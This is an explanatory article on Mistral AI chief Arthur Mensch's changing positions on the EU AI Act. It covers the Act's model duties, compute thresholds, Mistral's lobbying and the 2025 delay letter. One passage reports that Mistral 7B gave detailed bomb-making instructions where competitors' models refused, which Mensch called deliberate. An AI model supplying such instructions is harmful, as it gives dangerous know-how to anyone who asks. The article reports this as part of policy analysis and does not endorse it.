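# Arthur Mensch, Mistral and the EU AI Act

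## What the AI Act asks of model developers, and where Mistral fits

Arthur Mensch is the co-founder and chief executive of Mistral AI, a French company that develops large language models, which are AI systems that learn from text and produce it. Since 2023 he has taken three public positions on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In November 2023, while the text was still being negotiated, he opposed including rules on AI models. In March 2025, when the Act was in force and included such rules, he called it workable. In July 2025 he signed an open letter asking for a two-year delay. These positions may be more consistent than they look, because the Act contains several sets of rules with separate starting dates, and a person can accept one set while wanting another postponed.

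Mensch was a researcher at Google DeepMind before founding Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. The company publishes the weights of many of its models (the numbers a model learns in training, also called parameters), so anyone can download, run and modify them. It earns its money from businesses and governments, which pay for hosted models, customised versions and, more recently, computing capacity in Europe. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) set out plans for up to one gigawatt of this capacity by 2030. Lample's science team has grown from three people to roughly 300, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

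### Rules for uses and rules for models

Most of the AI Act concerns how people use AI. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It lists sensitive areas, including hiring, credit and education, and treats AI systems for those areas as high-risk. AI that serves as a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, is also high-risk. Anyone who puts a high-risk system on the market must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep documentation and logs, design it so that people can oversee it, and put it through a conformity assessment before sale. The Act also sets some lighter disclosure duties. For example, chatbot users must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine.

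The rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which negotiators added to the Commission's original draft, apply to the developer of the model, whatever customers later do with it. Suppose a recruitment firm builds a tool that ranks job applicants and runs it on a Mistral model. The firm is the provider of a high-risk system and must meet the heavy requirements for such systems. Mistral, as the provider of a GPAI model, has the same duties it would have if the customer had built a recipe app. If Mistral sold the ranking tool itself, it would have both sets of duties.

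Almost any commercial language model falls into the general-purpose AI (GPAI) category. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the rule of thumb that a model counts if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A model that meets these criteria but can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not count.

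Every GPAI developer has four main duties. It must keep technical documentation on the model, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities when they ask. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. And it must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

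The law places extra duties on developers of a smaller group of models, called GPAI models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models. These developers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks for as long as it lives, report serious incidents to the authorities, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for a GPAI model. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, from the Commission's online copy of the law as amended up to July 2026, still gives this threshold and allows the Commission to change it as technology changes.

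### What open models are excused from

The Act's exemption for open-source models matters a good deal to Mistral because it publishes the weights of so many of its models. A developer who qualifies need not keep the technical documentation or write the information pack for companies that build on the model. The exemption also removes the duty to appoint a representative in the EU, which only applies to developers based elsewhere. Qualifying developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data because, the European Commission reasons, publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it.

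Those are the sensitive ones for Mistral. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, an assessment by a research centre at Stanford University, gave the company zero on data acquisition and cited its statement that "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The duty to publish a summary limits that policy, though how much depends on the detail a developer supplies. AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B*, an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gave the summary for one of Mistral's small models a C, with about 58% for transparency. The summary mostly followed the Commission's template but gave less detail than required, with no list of the web domains Mistral had crawled.

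To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. Research-only licences don't qualify, nor do licences that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. A model that people can reach only through the developer's paid platform doesn't qualify either. Developers can still sell optional support or premium tools alongside a free model.

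Mistral's models fall on both sides of this line. Large 2, its flagship of July 2024, had downloadable weights, but Willison noted at the time in *Mistral Large 2* that its licence allowed only research and non-commercial use. By the Commission's criteria, that was not an open-source release. Large 3, of December 2025, carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3*, so its licence should pass. Franzen reported that Mistral planned a custom licence for Large 4, which appeared in October 2026, so that model's status would depend on the terms.

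The exemption does not apply to models above the systemic-risk threshold. An open model in that tier has the same obligations as a closed one, including documentation. Crossing the 10^25 threshold therefore changes more for an open-weight developer than for a closed one, because the open-weight developer loses the exemption as well as taking on the extra safety duties.

### The original timetable and the fines

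The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts were to start applying over three years. These are the dates as the legislators first adopted them, before the digital omnibus changed some of them:

| Date | What was to begin |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most high-risk duties; the Commission's power to enforce the GPAI duties |
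| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025; high-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

For a year, the duties bound GPAI developers, but the European Commission could not fine them. The Commission insisted that the duties still applied, and it invited developers who expected trouble complying to come forward with a plan. It promised "particular consideration" to companies that had never before marketed a model with systemic risk. It did not expect developers to retrain older models where that was impossible.

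The two-year grace period for older models may also cover later updates to them, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life. Mistral released Medium 3.0 in May 2025, early enough to qualify for the grace period. It lists Medium 3.1 (August 2025) as an update and Medium 3.5 (April 2026) as a version in the same family. If Medium 3.5 comes from the same original training run, its deadline would also be August 2027. If Mistral trained it from scratch, the duties applied from the day of release.

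Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand information from a GPAI developer, test its model, order changes or a withdrawal from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for a small developer than for Google. A developer can make its dealings with the AI Office easier by signing the voluntary code of practice of July 2025, which sets out ways to meet the duties. The Commission may also count adherence to the code in the developer's favour when setting a fine.

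### Which Mistral models cross the threshold

Much of the threshold's appeal to regulators is that a developer can estimate before training starts whether a model will cross it. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but a company has to book its chips in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

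For an ordinary "dense" language model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the guidelines give a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token during training. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training procedure calculates how to correct the model.

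Mistral says Large 2 has 123 billion parameters, all of them active. Training it therefore takes about 6 × 123 billion, or 738 billion, operations per token. At that rate, a model of this size passes the 10^25 threshold if it is trained on more than about 13.6 trillion tokens.

Several recent Mistral models are not dense. They use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only a small part of the network, so that the active parameters determine the cost. The same sum for four of the company's larger models comes out as follows:

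| Model | Release | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion (all) | 13.6 trillion |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | 41 billion of 675 billion | 41 trillion |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 128 billion (all) | 13.0 trillion |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | 49 billion of 1 trillion | 34 trillion |

Mistral has published the sizes of Large 3 (Mistral, 2025) and Large 4, and The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code* gives the size of Medium 3.5. Mistral does not disclose the token counts, so outsiders have to estimate them.

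Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used to train AI models, estimates that the first Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train and Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25. It marks both figures as low-precision. It derived the first from the reported training cost and the rental price of chips, and the second partly from benchmark scores, a method it found to be off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Mistral was the only EU-based developer on Epoch's list of 33 models above the threshold, compiled around mid-2025.

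The Large 2 figure may be too high, because it implies about 28 trillion training tokens. Epoch's more precise figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released a day earlier, implies under 16 trillion. If Mistral had used as much text as Meta, the figure for Large 2 would have been about 1.15 × 10^25, which is barely over the threshold and well within the error of any such estimate. The question matters little legally now, since Mistral retired the model in March 2025, before the duties began.

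It is harder to tell whether Large 3 reached the threshold of 10^25 operations. Franzen reports that Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. At half their peak speed, which the Commission assumes in its own worked examples, the chips would have needed about eleven weeks to reach the threshold. The chip count can't settle the question without the length of the training run. Mistral classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model" and does not mention systemic risk. This is only weak evidence that the model is below the threshold, because models with systemic risk are general-purpose models too.

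Large 4 probably crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and Franzen reports that this took about two months. The guidelines allow an estimate that multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. With 3,800 chips, sixty days and a peak of roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second per chip, the total is about 2.5 × 10^25 at half the peak speed and 1.5 × 10^25 at 30%. It would stay under 10^25 only if the chips averaged about a fifth of their peak or less. This estimate uses rounded public figures and could be too high if, say, only some of the chips ran for the whole period. But it also leaves out the three further weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that Mistral carried out before releasing the weights, which the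 law also counts.

Crossing the compute threshold creates a presumption that a developer may contest by showing that its model, despite the compute, does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission says that this standard will rise as the field advances. Evidence of safeguards does not help, because managing a model's risks well does not remove them. A company some way behind the American laboratories could make a respectable case, but Mistral's marketing would make that harder. At the October preview, Mistral placed Large 4 among the five best models in the world on an independent cybersecurity index. It also reported the highest score of any model on one of the index's tests, where leading closed models had scored near zero because they refused the task. Three weeks later, a chart from Mistral showed two Chinese open-weight models ahead of Large 4 on the same index, which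 would better support its case.

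## Regulate uses, not models: Mensch's argument in 2023

The AI Act began as a law about applications. As general models spread, the national governments and then the European Parliament added duties for model developers. By autumn 2023 the two sides were arguing over "foundation models", then the term for large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The argument took place in the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, governments and Commission settle the text of an EU law. On 16 November Mensch published a statement online explaining why he thought the new duties were a mistake.

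Willison (2023) reproduced the central passage of Mensch's argument. Mensch described a foundation model as the engine behind some AI applications and wrote, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He argued that harm comes from what people do with a tool. Criminals can use the C programming language to write malware, and lawmakers respond by banning the malware rather than the language. In his view, a language model is a more abstract way of programming a computer than C, and nothing in its behaviour justifies a different kind of law.

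In the same statement, Mensch supported regulating AI through binding product-safety law, with stricter rules for riskier uses, and said the Act's early drafts had the balance about right. He also expected such law to affect model developers indirectly. According to TubeGraph, a site that summarises recorded interviews, he told the investment firm Redpoint that pressure on application makers would create "second order pressure" on the companies that supply their models. For example, if the law requires the recruitment firm that ranks job applicants with a Mistral model to prove that its tool is accurate and fair, the firm will look for a model that makes this easy to prove, and developers will compete to offer one.

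### Whether a model is only a tool

The engine comparison fits poorly with how developers earn their money. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, pointed out in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) that OpenAI charges for access to its models and treats them as products. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* likewise noted that programming interfaces connect developers directly with end users. Mensch's argument partly answers this, since a developer that builds a chatbot on its model has made a product, and product rules apply to it. But a general chatbot is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so under a purely use-based law its maker would have to do little more than tell users they are talking to a machine. Paid access to the bare model, which Mistral also sells, would fall outside the rules until a customer built something with it.

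The comparison with C is weak for a different reason, because a programmer has to know how to write malware in C, whereas a language model can supply that knowledge. This was the Future of Life Institute's reason for treating models differently from hammers and other general tools. Mensch's remark that models work at a higher level of abstraction than C rather helps his critics, because higher abstraction means that the user needs less skill.

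Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported that Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, gave detailed instructions for making a bomb when its competitors' models refused. "It was not a mistake," Mensch told a Sifted conference that October. He thought the safest method was to build a model that could answer anything and then instruct it what to refuse. In his view, the application maker would be responsible for safe distribution, and companies like Mistral should supply the tools for restricting the model.

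That division of labour makes sense when a business stands between the model and the public. But Mistral 7B was free to download, so someone who wants bomb-making instructions can run it at home, making the application maker and the wrongdoer the same person. That user won't ask Mistral for a safer model, so product law puts no pressure on the company through them. How much this matters depends on how much the model adds to what the person could have found in a library or online. A small model in 2023 probably didn't add much, which favours Mensch, but his argument was about models in general and set no level of capability above which the conclusion would change.

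### Who can fix a model, and who pays

Even when a responsible business stands between the developer and the user, it may be unable to deal with the model's risks. The Future of Life Institute argued that developers have to govern their training data and test for cybersecurity and predictability, because a customer can't do all of this from outside. For example, a customer can reduce factual mistakes in its own application, but a more accurate underlying model would improve every application built on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, carried a similar warning that weak security in a model passes down to everything that depends on it.

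Open weights weaken this objection. Sifted reported Mistral's argument that application developers trust an open model more because they can access and modify all of it. They can test the model for as long as they like and train it further, but Mistral does not disclose the training data. A firm that finds its applicant-ranking tool biased can therefore try to correct the result but cannot trace the cause.

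Regulating only applications also adds to the cost of compliance, because a hundred small companies building on the same model would each have to check it. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* argued that large developers would shift the responsibility for compliance onto their customers, especially small ones. It called for an outside body to assess the biggest models, while sparing start-ups. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* addressed an easy way for developers to shift responsibility, which is to forbid high-risk use in their terms and so escape responsibility for it.

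Mensch replied that a developer that leaves its customers with all the work will lose them to a competitor that supplies good documentation and filters. This is plausible for a bank choosing among several suppliers, but less so for a ten-person firm that has built its product around one model and has no leverage over the developer. The Future of Life Institute also expected there to be fewer suppliers to choose from. The pressure on developers also depends on how much the product rules require of their customers. Most applications are not high-risk, so their makers have little legal reason to demand anything.

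### The dispute over tiers

By mid-November the Spanish government, which was chairing the national governments' side of the negotiations, had proposed a compromise with two tiers: basic transparency duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. Mensch accepted that this was intended to give small companies room to experiment, but he expected the opposite effect. He argued that established companies could afford to comply with the heavier duties and newcomers without an army of lawyers could not, so the law would reserve the most advanced models for incumbents, none of them European. He added that Mistral did not want lighter rules below a threshold because it intended to compete at the top.

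Mensch also objected to the drafting, because the text he was responding to classified models by capability without giving a test for it. If models had to be classified, he preferred to do it by evaluating finished models, with training compute as the next best criterion. In a joint industry letter, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) made a related complaint that nobody can measure whether a model is "high-impact".

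Others who worried about incumbents drew the opposite conclusion about tiers. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, warned that imposing every duty on every developer would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and argued for varying the duties for that reason. Open Future, a group that supports open-source AI, published *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* in 2023. Since July of that year it had argued, with Hugging Face and GitHub, for basic duties on all models and further ones for large commercial developers.

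Mensch's argument against tiers therefore holds only if complying with the upper tier costs enough to keep out a well-funded newcomer. Verfassungsblog put compliance at about 1% of the cost of developing a model. For a model that costs €20 million, that is €200,000. Mistral, which had raised €105 million four weeks after its launch, could have paid that. The estimate leaves out delay and legal uncertainty, which hurt small companies more, but it makes the claim that tiers would shut out newcomers look overstated.

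### The lobbying, on the record and by inference

Mistral's public opposition started five months before the November statement. In June 2023, Mensch, Lample and Lacroix signed *Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to the EU institutions from about 150 executives and others, including the heads of Siemens and Renault. The signatories complained that Parliament's text would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases". They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert regulator.

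They also wrote that duty of care in developing models and safety testing before release were requirements "that must be enforced". By signing in June, Mensch endorsed enforced testing of models, provided that the rules stayed flexible. That is hard to reconcile with his position in November, when he wanted the Act to deal only with products. The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023) found his signature surprising because Mistral had promised to comply fully with the coming Act and to use only publicly available training data, which might have given it an advantage over American rivals.

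Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022, signed the letter as a former minister. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, he was one of the letter's three initiators. He then led Mistral's lobbying on the Act. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, called him a cofounder of the company, and O later said the same under oath to an inquiry of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, though people often describe him as an adviser. He had called for more regulation while in office, but by October 2023 he was warning, in an interview quoted by VentureBeat, that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" depending on its final shape.

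O also had money at stake. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. That was probably a gain on paper, since the company was private and less than a year old. It would equal a little over 1% of Mistral at its December 2023 valuation of about $2 billion. Corporate Europe Observatory also wrote that France's ethics authority had barred O, after he left office, from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government's Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023) reported that French senators criticised his role that December.

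Mistral certainly had access to policymakers. Its representatives met Roberto Viola, who headed the Commission department in charge of the Act, just over two months after the company was founded, and Mistral attended a dinner with President Macron. Mensch and O both sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German developer, "tipped the scales". Its evidence includes a post by Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French start-up, who was delighted that the state had announced something a week after he suggested it. Polu was describing his own experience, and the quotation omits what the state announced.

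The link between lobbying and government policy is easier to trace in Germany. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November, and argued in its lobbying papers that the law should cover applications and not models, a position the German government later adopted. In France, the government may well have had doubts before Mistral lobbied it. Macron was already asking for regulation to keep pace with innovation in May 2023, the month Mistral launched according to the Irish Times, and his digital minister voiced similar concerns in early June. O could have strengthened a view that his former colleagues already held, or Mistral could have changed their minds. We can't tell which from the meetings alone.

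At a negotiating session on 10 November, France and Germany asked for the planned rules on foundation models to be withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives walked out. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the two governments had said the rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament, told the IAPP that he left the room giving the Act a 10% chance at best. Mensch's statement came six days later, so it defended a position the two governments had already taken.

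On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). It followed Mensch's reasoning closely in one place, locating the risk "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". It proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document covering such things as the number of parameters, intended uses, limitations, studies of bias and security tests. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them later if developers repeatedly breached the code and failed to correct the problem.

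This was more than Mensch had asked for, and it relied on voluntary commitments, which he had written were worth little. The governments also had their own reason for opposing tiers. The Decoder reported that they feared customers would trust smaller European developers less if a code bound only the big, mostly American ones.

Parliament reacted badly. One of its officials told Euractiv (2023), "This is a declaration of war." Open Future called mandatory self-regulation an oxymoron, and the Future of Life Institute noted that model cards were already common in the industry and that X had simply left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the Parliament, wrote in a post that Meyer quoted that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for customers, which was what Parliament wanted to put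 in the law.

### What the December deal gave each side

The negotiators reached agreement on the night of 8–9 December 2023, after some 36 hours of talks. Set against the November positions, the result was this:

| Issue | Mensch | France, Germany and Italy | The deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for models | None; regulate products | Codes of conduct with compulsory model cards | Binding duties for all general-purpose models |
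| Tiers | Opposed | Opposed | Two tiers |
| Test for the upper tier | Evaluation of the finished model, or else compute | No upper tier | Training compute above 10^25 operations |
| Sanctions | Through product law | None at first | Fines, though the final text delayed them by a year |
| Open models | Favourable treatment | No specific proposal | Partial exemption, except in the upper tier |

The AI Act regulates models as well as their uses, which Mensch had opposed, and it imposes legal obligations where the three governments had wanted codes of conduct. Much of the documentation it requires from every developer resembles the model card the governments had proposed, but their paper did not include the copyright policy or the summary of training data.

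VentureBeat nevertheless said Mistral's lobbying seemed to have succeeded, pointing to the exemption for open models, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that most of Parliament's binding obligations had gone. Both verdicts make sense compared with the text Parliament adopted in June. But the three governments achieved little compared with the Spanish compromise of mid-November, which already had basic transparency for everyone and stricter duties for the top tier. Mistral's most likely success is the exemption for open models, though it shares the credit with Open Future and its allies. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023), a law professor who had signed the June letter alongside Mensch, congratulated the lawmakers who "stayed strong" but criticised how they had handled foundation models and open source.

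The level of the threshold looked like another gain. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that only GPT-4 exceeded it at the time, which would have left Mistral in the lower tier with nearly everyone else. But in February 2024 Mistral released the first Mistral Large, which Epoch AI's rough estimate puts just above the threshold.

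## From a "workable" law to a request for two years' delay

On 26 February 2024, Mistral launched Mistral Large and announced a partnership with Microsoft. According to RTÉ's *Microsoft's deal with Mistral AI faces EU scrutiny*, Microsoft invested €15 million, which would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round, and agreed to offer Mistral's models on its cloud service, Azure. Mistral also gained access to Microsoft's computing power.

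Eleven weeks earlier, the French government had been opposing binding rules for companies like Mistral, arguing that Europe needed its own AI champions. Some of the legislators who had supported such rules now felt cheated. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked closely on the Act, said that "European regulators have been played" and that the argument about European champions seemed to have been a front for American technology companies. Her colleague Alexandra Geese called for an investigation. Brando Benifei, who had overseen the drafting for Parliament, called Mistral's lobbying legitimate but strong, and said the deal showed that Parliament had been right not to give way on models with systemic risk.

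In June 2024 the reporter Luca Bertuzzi wrote in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (2024) that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said the talks took "some months of work". Mistral was therefore negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied to soften the Act, which legislators would have wanted to know. But the overlap doesn't show that Mistral was lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. Mensch had signed an open letter against Parliament's text in June 2023, about eight months before the deal, and his argument hardly changed afterwards.

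Microsoft bought only a small part of the company. French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview* gives a valuation of €5.8 billion for Mistral's June 2024 funding round, and at that price €15 million comes to about a quarter of one per cent. Microsoft mattered more as a sales channel. In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, published by the investor Elad Gil, Mensch recalled that Azure brought in about 1,000 customers almost at once, because large companies find it easier to buy through a cloud they already use. When TIME asked Mensch in May 2024 whether Mistral could still be a sovereign European champion, he replied that it used four cloud providers and was "cloud independent by design". The four he named (Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave) are all American. Mistral could therefore drop any one of them but still depended on American companies.

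The deal weakened one of the two arguments for sparing Mistral from strict rules as a European champion. Governments had hoped that sparing it would make Europe less dependent on American technology, which was harder to argue once Mistral was reaching its customers through Azure. The other argument, that strict rules cost a small newcomer more than an established company, didn't depend on who sold Mistral's models.

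### What Mensch meant by "workable"

Mensch still objected to the principle of the Act after losing the argument in December 2023. The Redpoint interview in which he spoke of "second order pressure" on model developers was published on 28 March 2024 as Unsupervised Learning's *CEO and Co-Founder of Mistral Arthur Mensch on the Next Frontiers* (2024). He discusses the Act from just before the seventeen-minute mark. According to TubeGraph's summary, he considered it a mistake to make testing compulsory above a compute threshold, because a language model has too many possible uses for tests on the model alone to show that a product built on it is safe. He thought the hard problem was verifying a product whose output varies from one run to the next, and that the Act did nothing to solve it.

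He also said that Mistral could manage. It already evaluated its models and "red-teamed" them, deliberately attacking them to find failures. He blamed lobbying for the shift from rules for products to rules for models, though Mistral had lobbied hard itself.

He first used the word "workable" in the TIME interview, ten months before March 2025. When the interviewer reminded him of Cédric O's warning that the Act could kill Mistral, Mensch answered that it was "very workable with", because "the constraints that we have are constraints that we already meet". He gave the examples of documenting and evaluating the models. In the same conversation he repeated his comparison with the C programming language and said he saw no risk at all in releasing models openly. So he still thought the rules were wrong in principle, but he thought Mistral was already doing most of what they required.

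He had one reservation, about transparency of training data. Mistral would "really love to enable" it, he said, but much of the company's intellectual property lies in how it selects and treats its data, and a small company has little else to protect. He was confident that the two sides would find a compromise. Mistral has stayed guarded about its data since. Stanford CRFM gave it a zero, but that score measures voluntary disclosure, not compliance with the law.

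His remark to TIME also covered only what the Act demands of Mistral as a model developer. He did not say whether the high-risk duties, which fall mostly on Mistral's customers, were workable.

On 22 May, the French Sénat called Mensch before its economic affairs committee. French Tech Journal's account of the ninety-minute hearing highlights two obstacles for Mistral. French venture capital was too thinly spread to supply the early funding the company needed, so it had raised the money in the United States, and French labour rules slowed its recruitment of experienced people.

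By March 2025 the AI Act's bans on certain practices applied, and the duties for model developers were five months away. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*, reported that Mensch thought the Act had been premature and too focused on technology, but that he considered regulation "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem. Mensch was more worried about the fragmented European market and whether European companies were ambitious enough in adopting AI.

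This is faint praise. "Premature" and "too tech-focused" are milder versions of the 2023 objections, and a company can live with a law that it would never have passed. Mensch ranked the Act below market fragmentation as a problem, and a lesser problem can still be worth fixing. But the remark shows that he did not see the Act as the threat to Mistral's survival that O had warned of.

Mensch described the burden more concretely in May 2026, under oath before an inquiry of the lower house (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). The main burden on companies in Europe, he said, was the lack of a single market. He had signed hundreds of documents and opened dozens of bank accounts to set up in about ten countries, each with its own labour law, taxes and rules on stock options. Next came the laws on data, including the EU's data protection regulation, copyright law and the AI Act, which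 overlap but don't match. Mistral had five people working on compliance. He said that was "jouable" (doable) for a company of its size but would frighten someone thinking of starting one.

The five compliance staff make up half of one per cent of Mistral's 1,000 employees, and they deal with all these laws, not only the AI Act. In 2023 Mensch had warned that only companies with an army of lawyers could cope. Mistral started with about fifteen people besides its founders, and five compliance staff would have been a third of that team. His figures therefore support his claim that fixed costs weigh more on newcomers, at least if a start-up needs a compliance team of similar size. They also show that Mistral was no longer such a newcomer by 2026.

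### What the signatories asked for

On 3 July 2025, four months after the "workable" remark, the EU AI Champions Initiative published "Stop the Clock", an open letter signed by Mensch and addressed to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and three of her commissioners. The initiative is a group of European companies launched that February at the AI summit in Paris. General Catalyst, an American venture-capital firm that had invested in Mistral, leads the initiative and organised the letter.

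The signatories mainly asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" before the Act's main duties took effect. They asked to postpone the duties for GPAI developers from August 2025 to August 2027, and the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to August 2028. The bans, which had applied since February, would have stayed in place. The signatories didn't mention the Commission's power to fine GPAI developers, which was to start in August 2026. But the Commission could hardly fine anyone for breaching duties that did not yet apply, so the first possible fine would have been delayed by at least a year.

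They said the pause would allow companies "reasonable implementation" and leave time "for further simplification of the new rules". As well as a delay, they wanted the rules for both GPAI models and high-risk systems, along with other digital laws, to be simplified before the pause ended. They did not name any duty they would drop or shorten, saying only that they had detailed proposals ready.

They gave one specific reason for pausing the GPAI duties, which was that the code of practice "has yet to be released". Some press reports made the letter sound sharper than it was. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) said the companies complained that the code went beyond the law, and the IAPP quoted a line about this not being "a call for delay for delay's sake". Neither the complaint nor the line is in the text on the initiative's website.

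Reports also differ on how many people signed. The Decoder reported more than 45 companies, and Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported nearly 50 chief executives, while the website lists 58 names. The difference may come partly from late signatures and partly from how reporters counted, because six of the 58 represent associations or the initiative itself. SAP and Spotify belong to the initiative but did not sign.

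Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, are among the few companies on the list known for building general-purpose models. Most of the others make or sell something else, from aircraft (Airbus) to sugar (Südzucker). The Act would apply to them mainly as users of AI or as makers of products that contain it, so its duties for high-risk systems were their larger concern.

In 2023 Mensch had wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier ones, and the Act's high-risk duties do this. The letter he signed asked to postpone both those duties and the rules for models, so it covered the part of the Act he had supported as well as the part he had opposed.

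### The Commission's refusal

The Commission turned the request down the next day, 4 July. "There is no grace period, there is no pause," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, explaining that the dates were legal obligations. His denial of a grace period was slightly overstated, since the Act already gave GPAI developers a year before any fines.

The refusal was also less final than it sounded. According to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025), the Commission had said in June that it was open to a pause if the tools for complying weren't ready in time. Poland had raised the idea at a meeting of ministers on 5 June, and the Czech government wanted at least two years. Agence Europe reported that the Commission was not considering a general grace period "at this stage", and another spokesperson said that all options remained open for the simplification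 package due later in the year. That package, the digital omnibus, reopened the dates for the high-risk rules.

The letter came thirty days before the GPAI duties began, which left very little time to delay them in any case. The Commission can only propose a change to an EU law, and Parliament and the national governments must then adopt it.

### Whether lateness justified two years

The signatories were right that the code was late. It was due in May 2025, but the Commission received the final version on 10 July, 23 days before the duties started. The Commission's guidelines on which models the duties cover, and its template for the public summary of training data, came out later in July. Developers therefore had very little time, particularly for the summary, which was about the one subject Mensch had expressed doubts about in 2024.

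A delay of about two months does not by itself justify a two-year pause, though. Developers also had the year without fines, so one that read the code on the day it appeared had almost thirteen months before the first possible penalty. A postponement of a few months would have made up for the lost time. Once the code was out, the only specific reason in the letter for pausing the GPAI duties no longer applied.

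The case for delay was stronger for high-risk systems. Companies were waiting for the technical standards that turn a broad duty such as "manage the risks" into steps an engineer can follow and an assessor can check. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the law. It can also comply without one, but then it has to work out what is sufficient and defend its answer. A manufacturer that designs a product years ahead can lose a lot of money by guessing wrong. Even so, the lateness of the standards is a better reason to tie the start date to their publication than to delay it by a fixed two years, which could turn out too long or too short.

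On 9 July, opponents of a delay sent the Commission their own letter, EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The signatories were nine academics and other experts and 43 organisations, including the digital-rights network EDRi, Amnesty International and the European consumer organisation BEUC. They called it "especially regrettable" that parts of industry were using the missing standards to argue for a delay, because companies help to write those standards and were, they said, mainly responsible for the standards being late.

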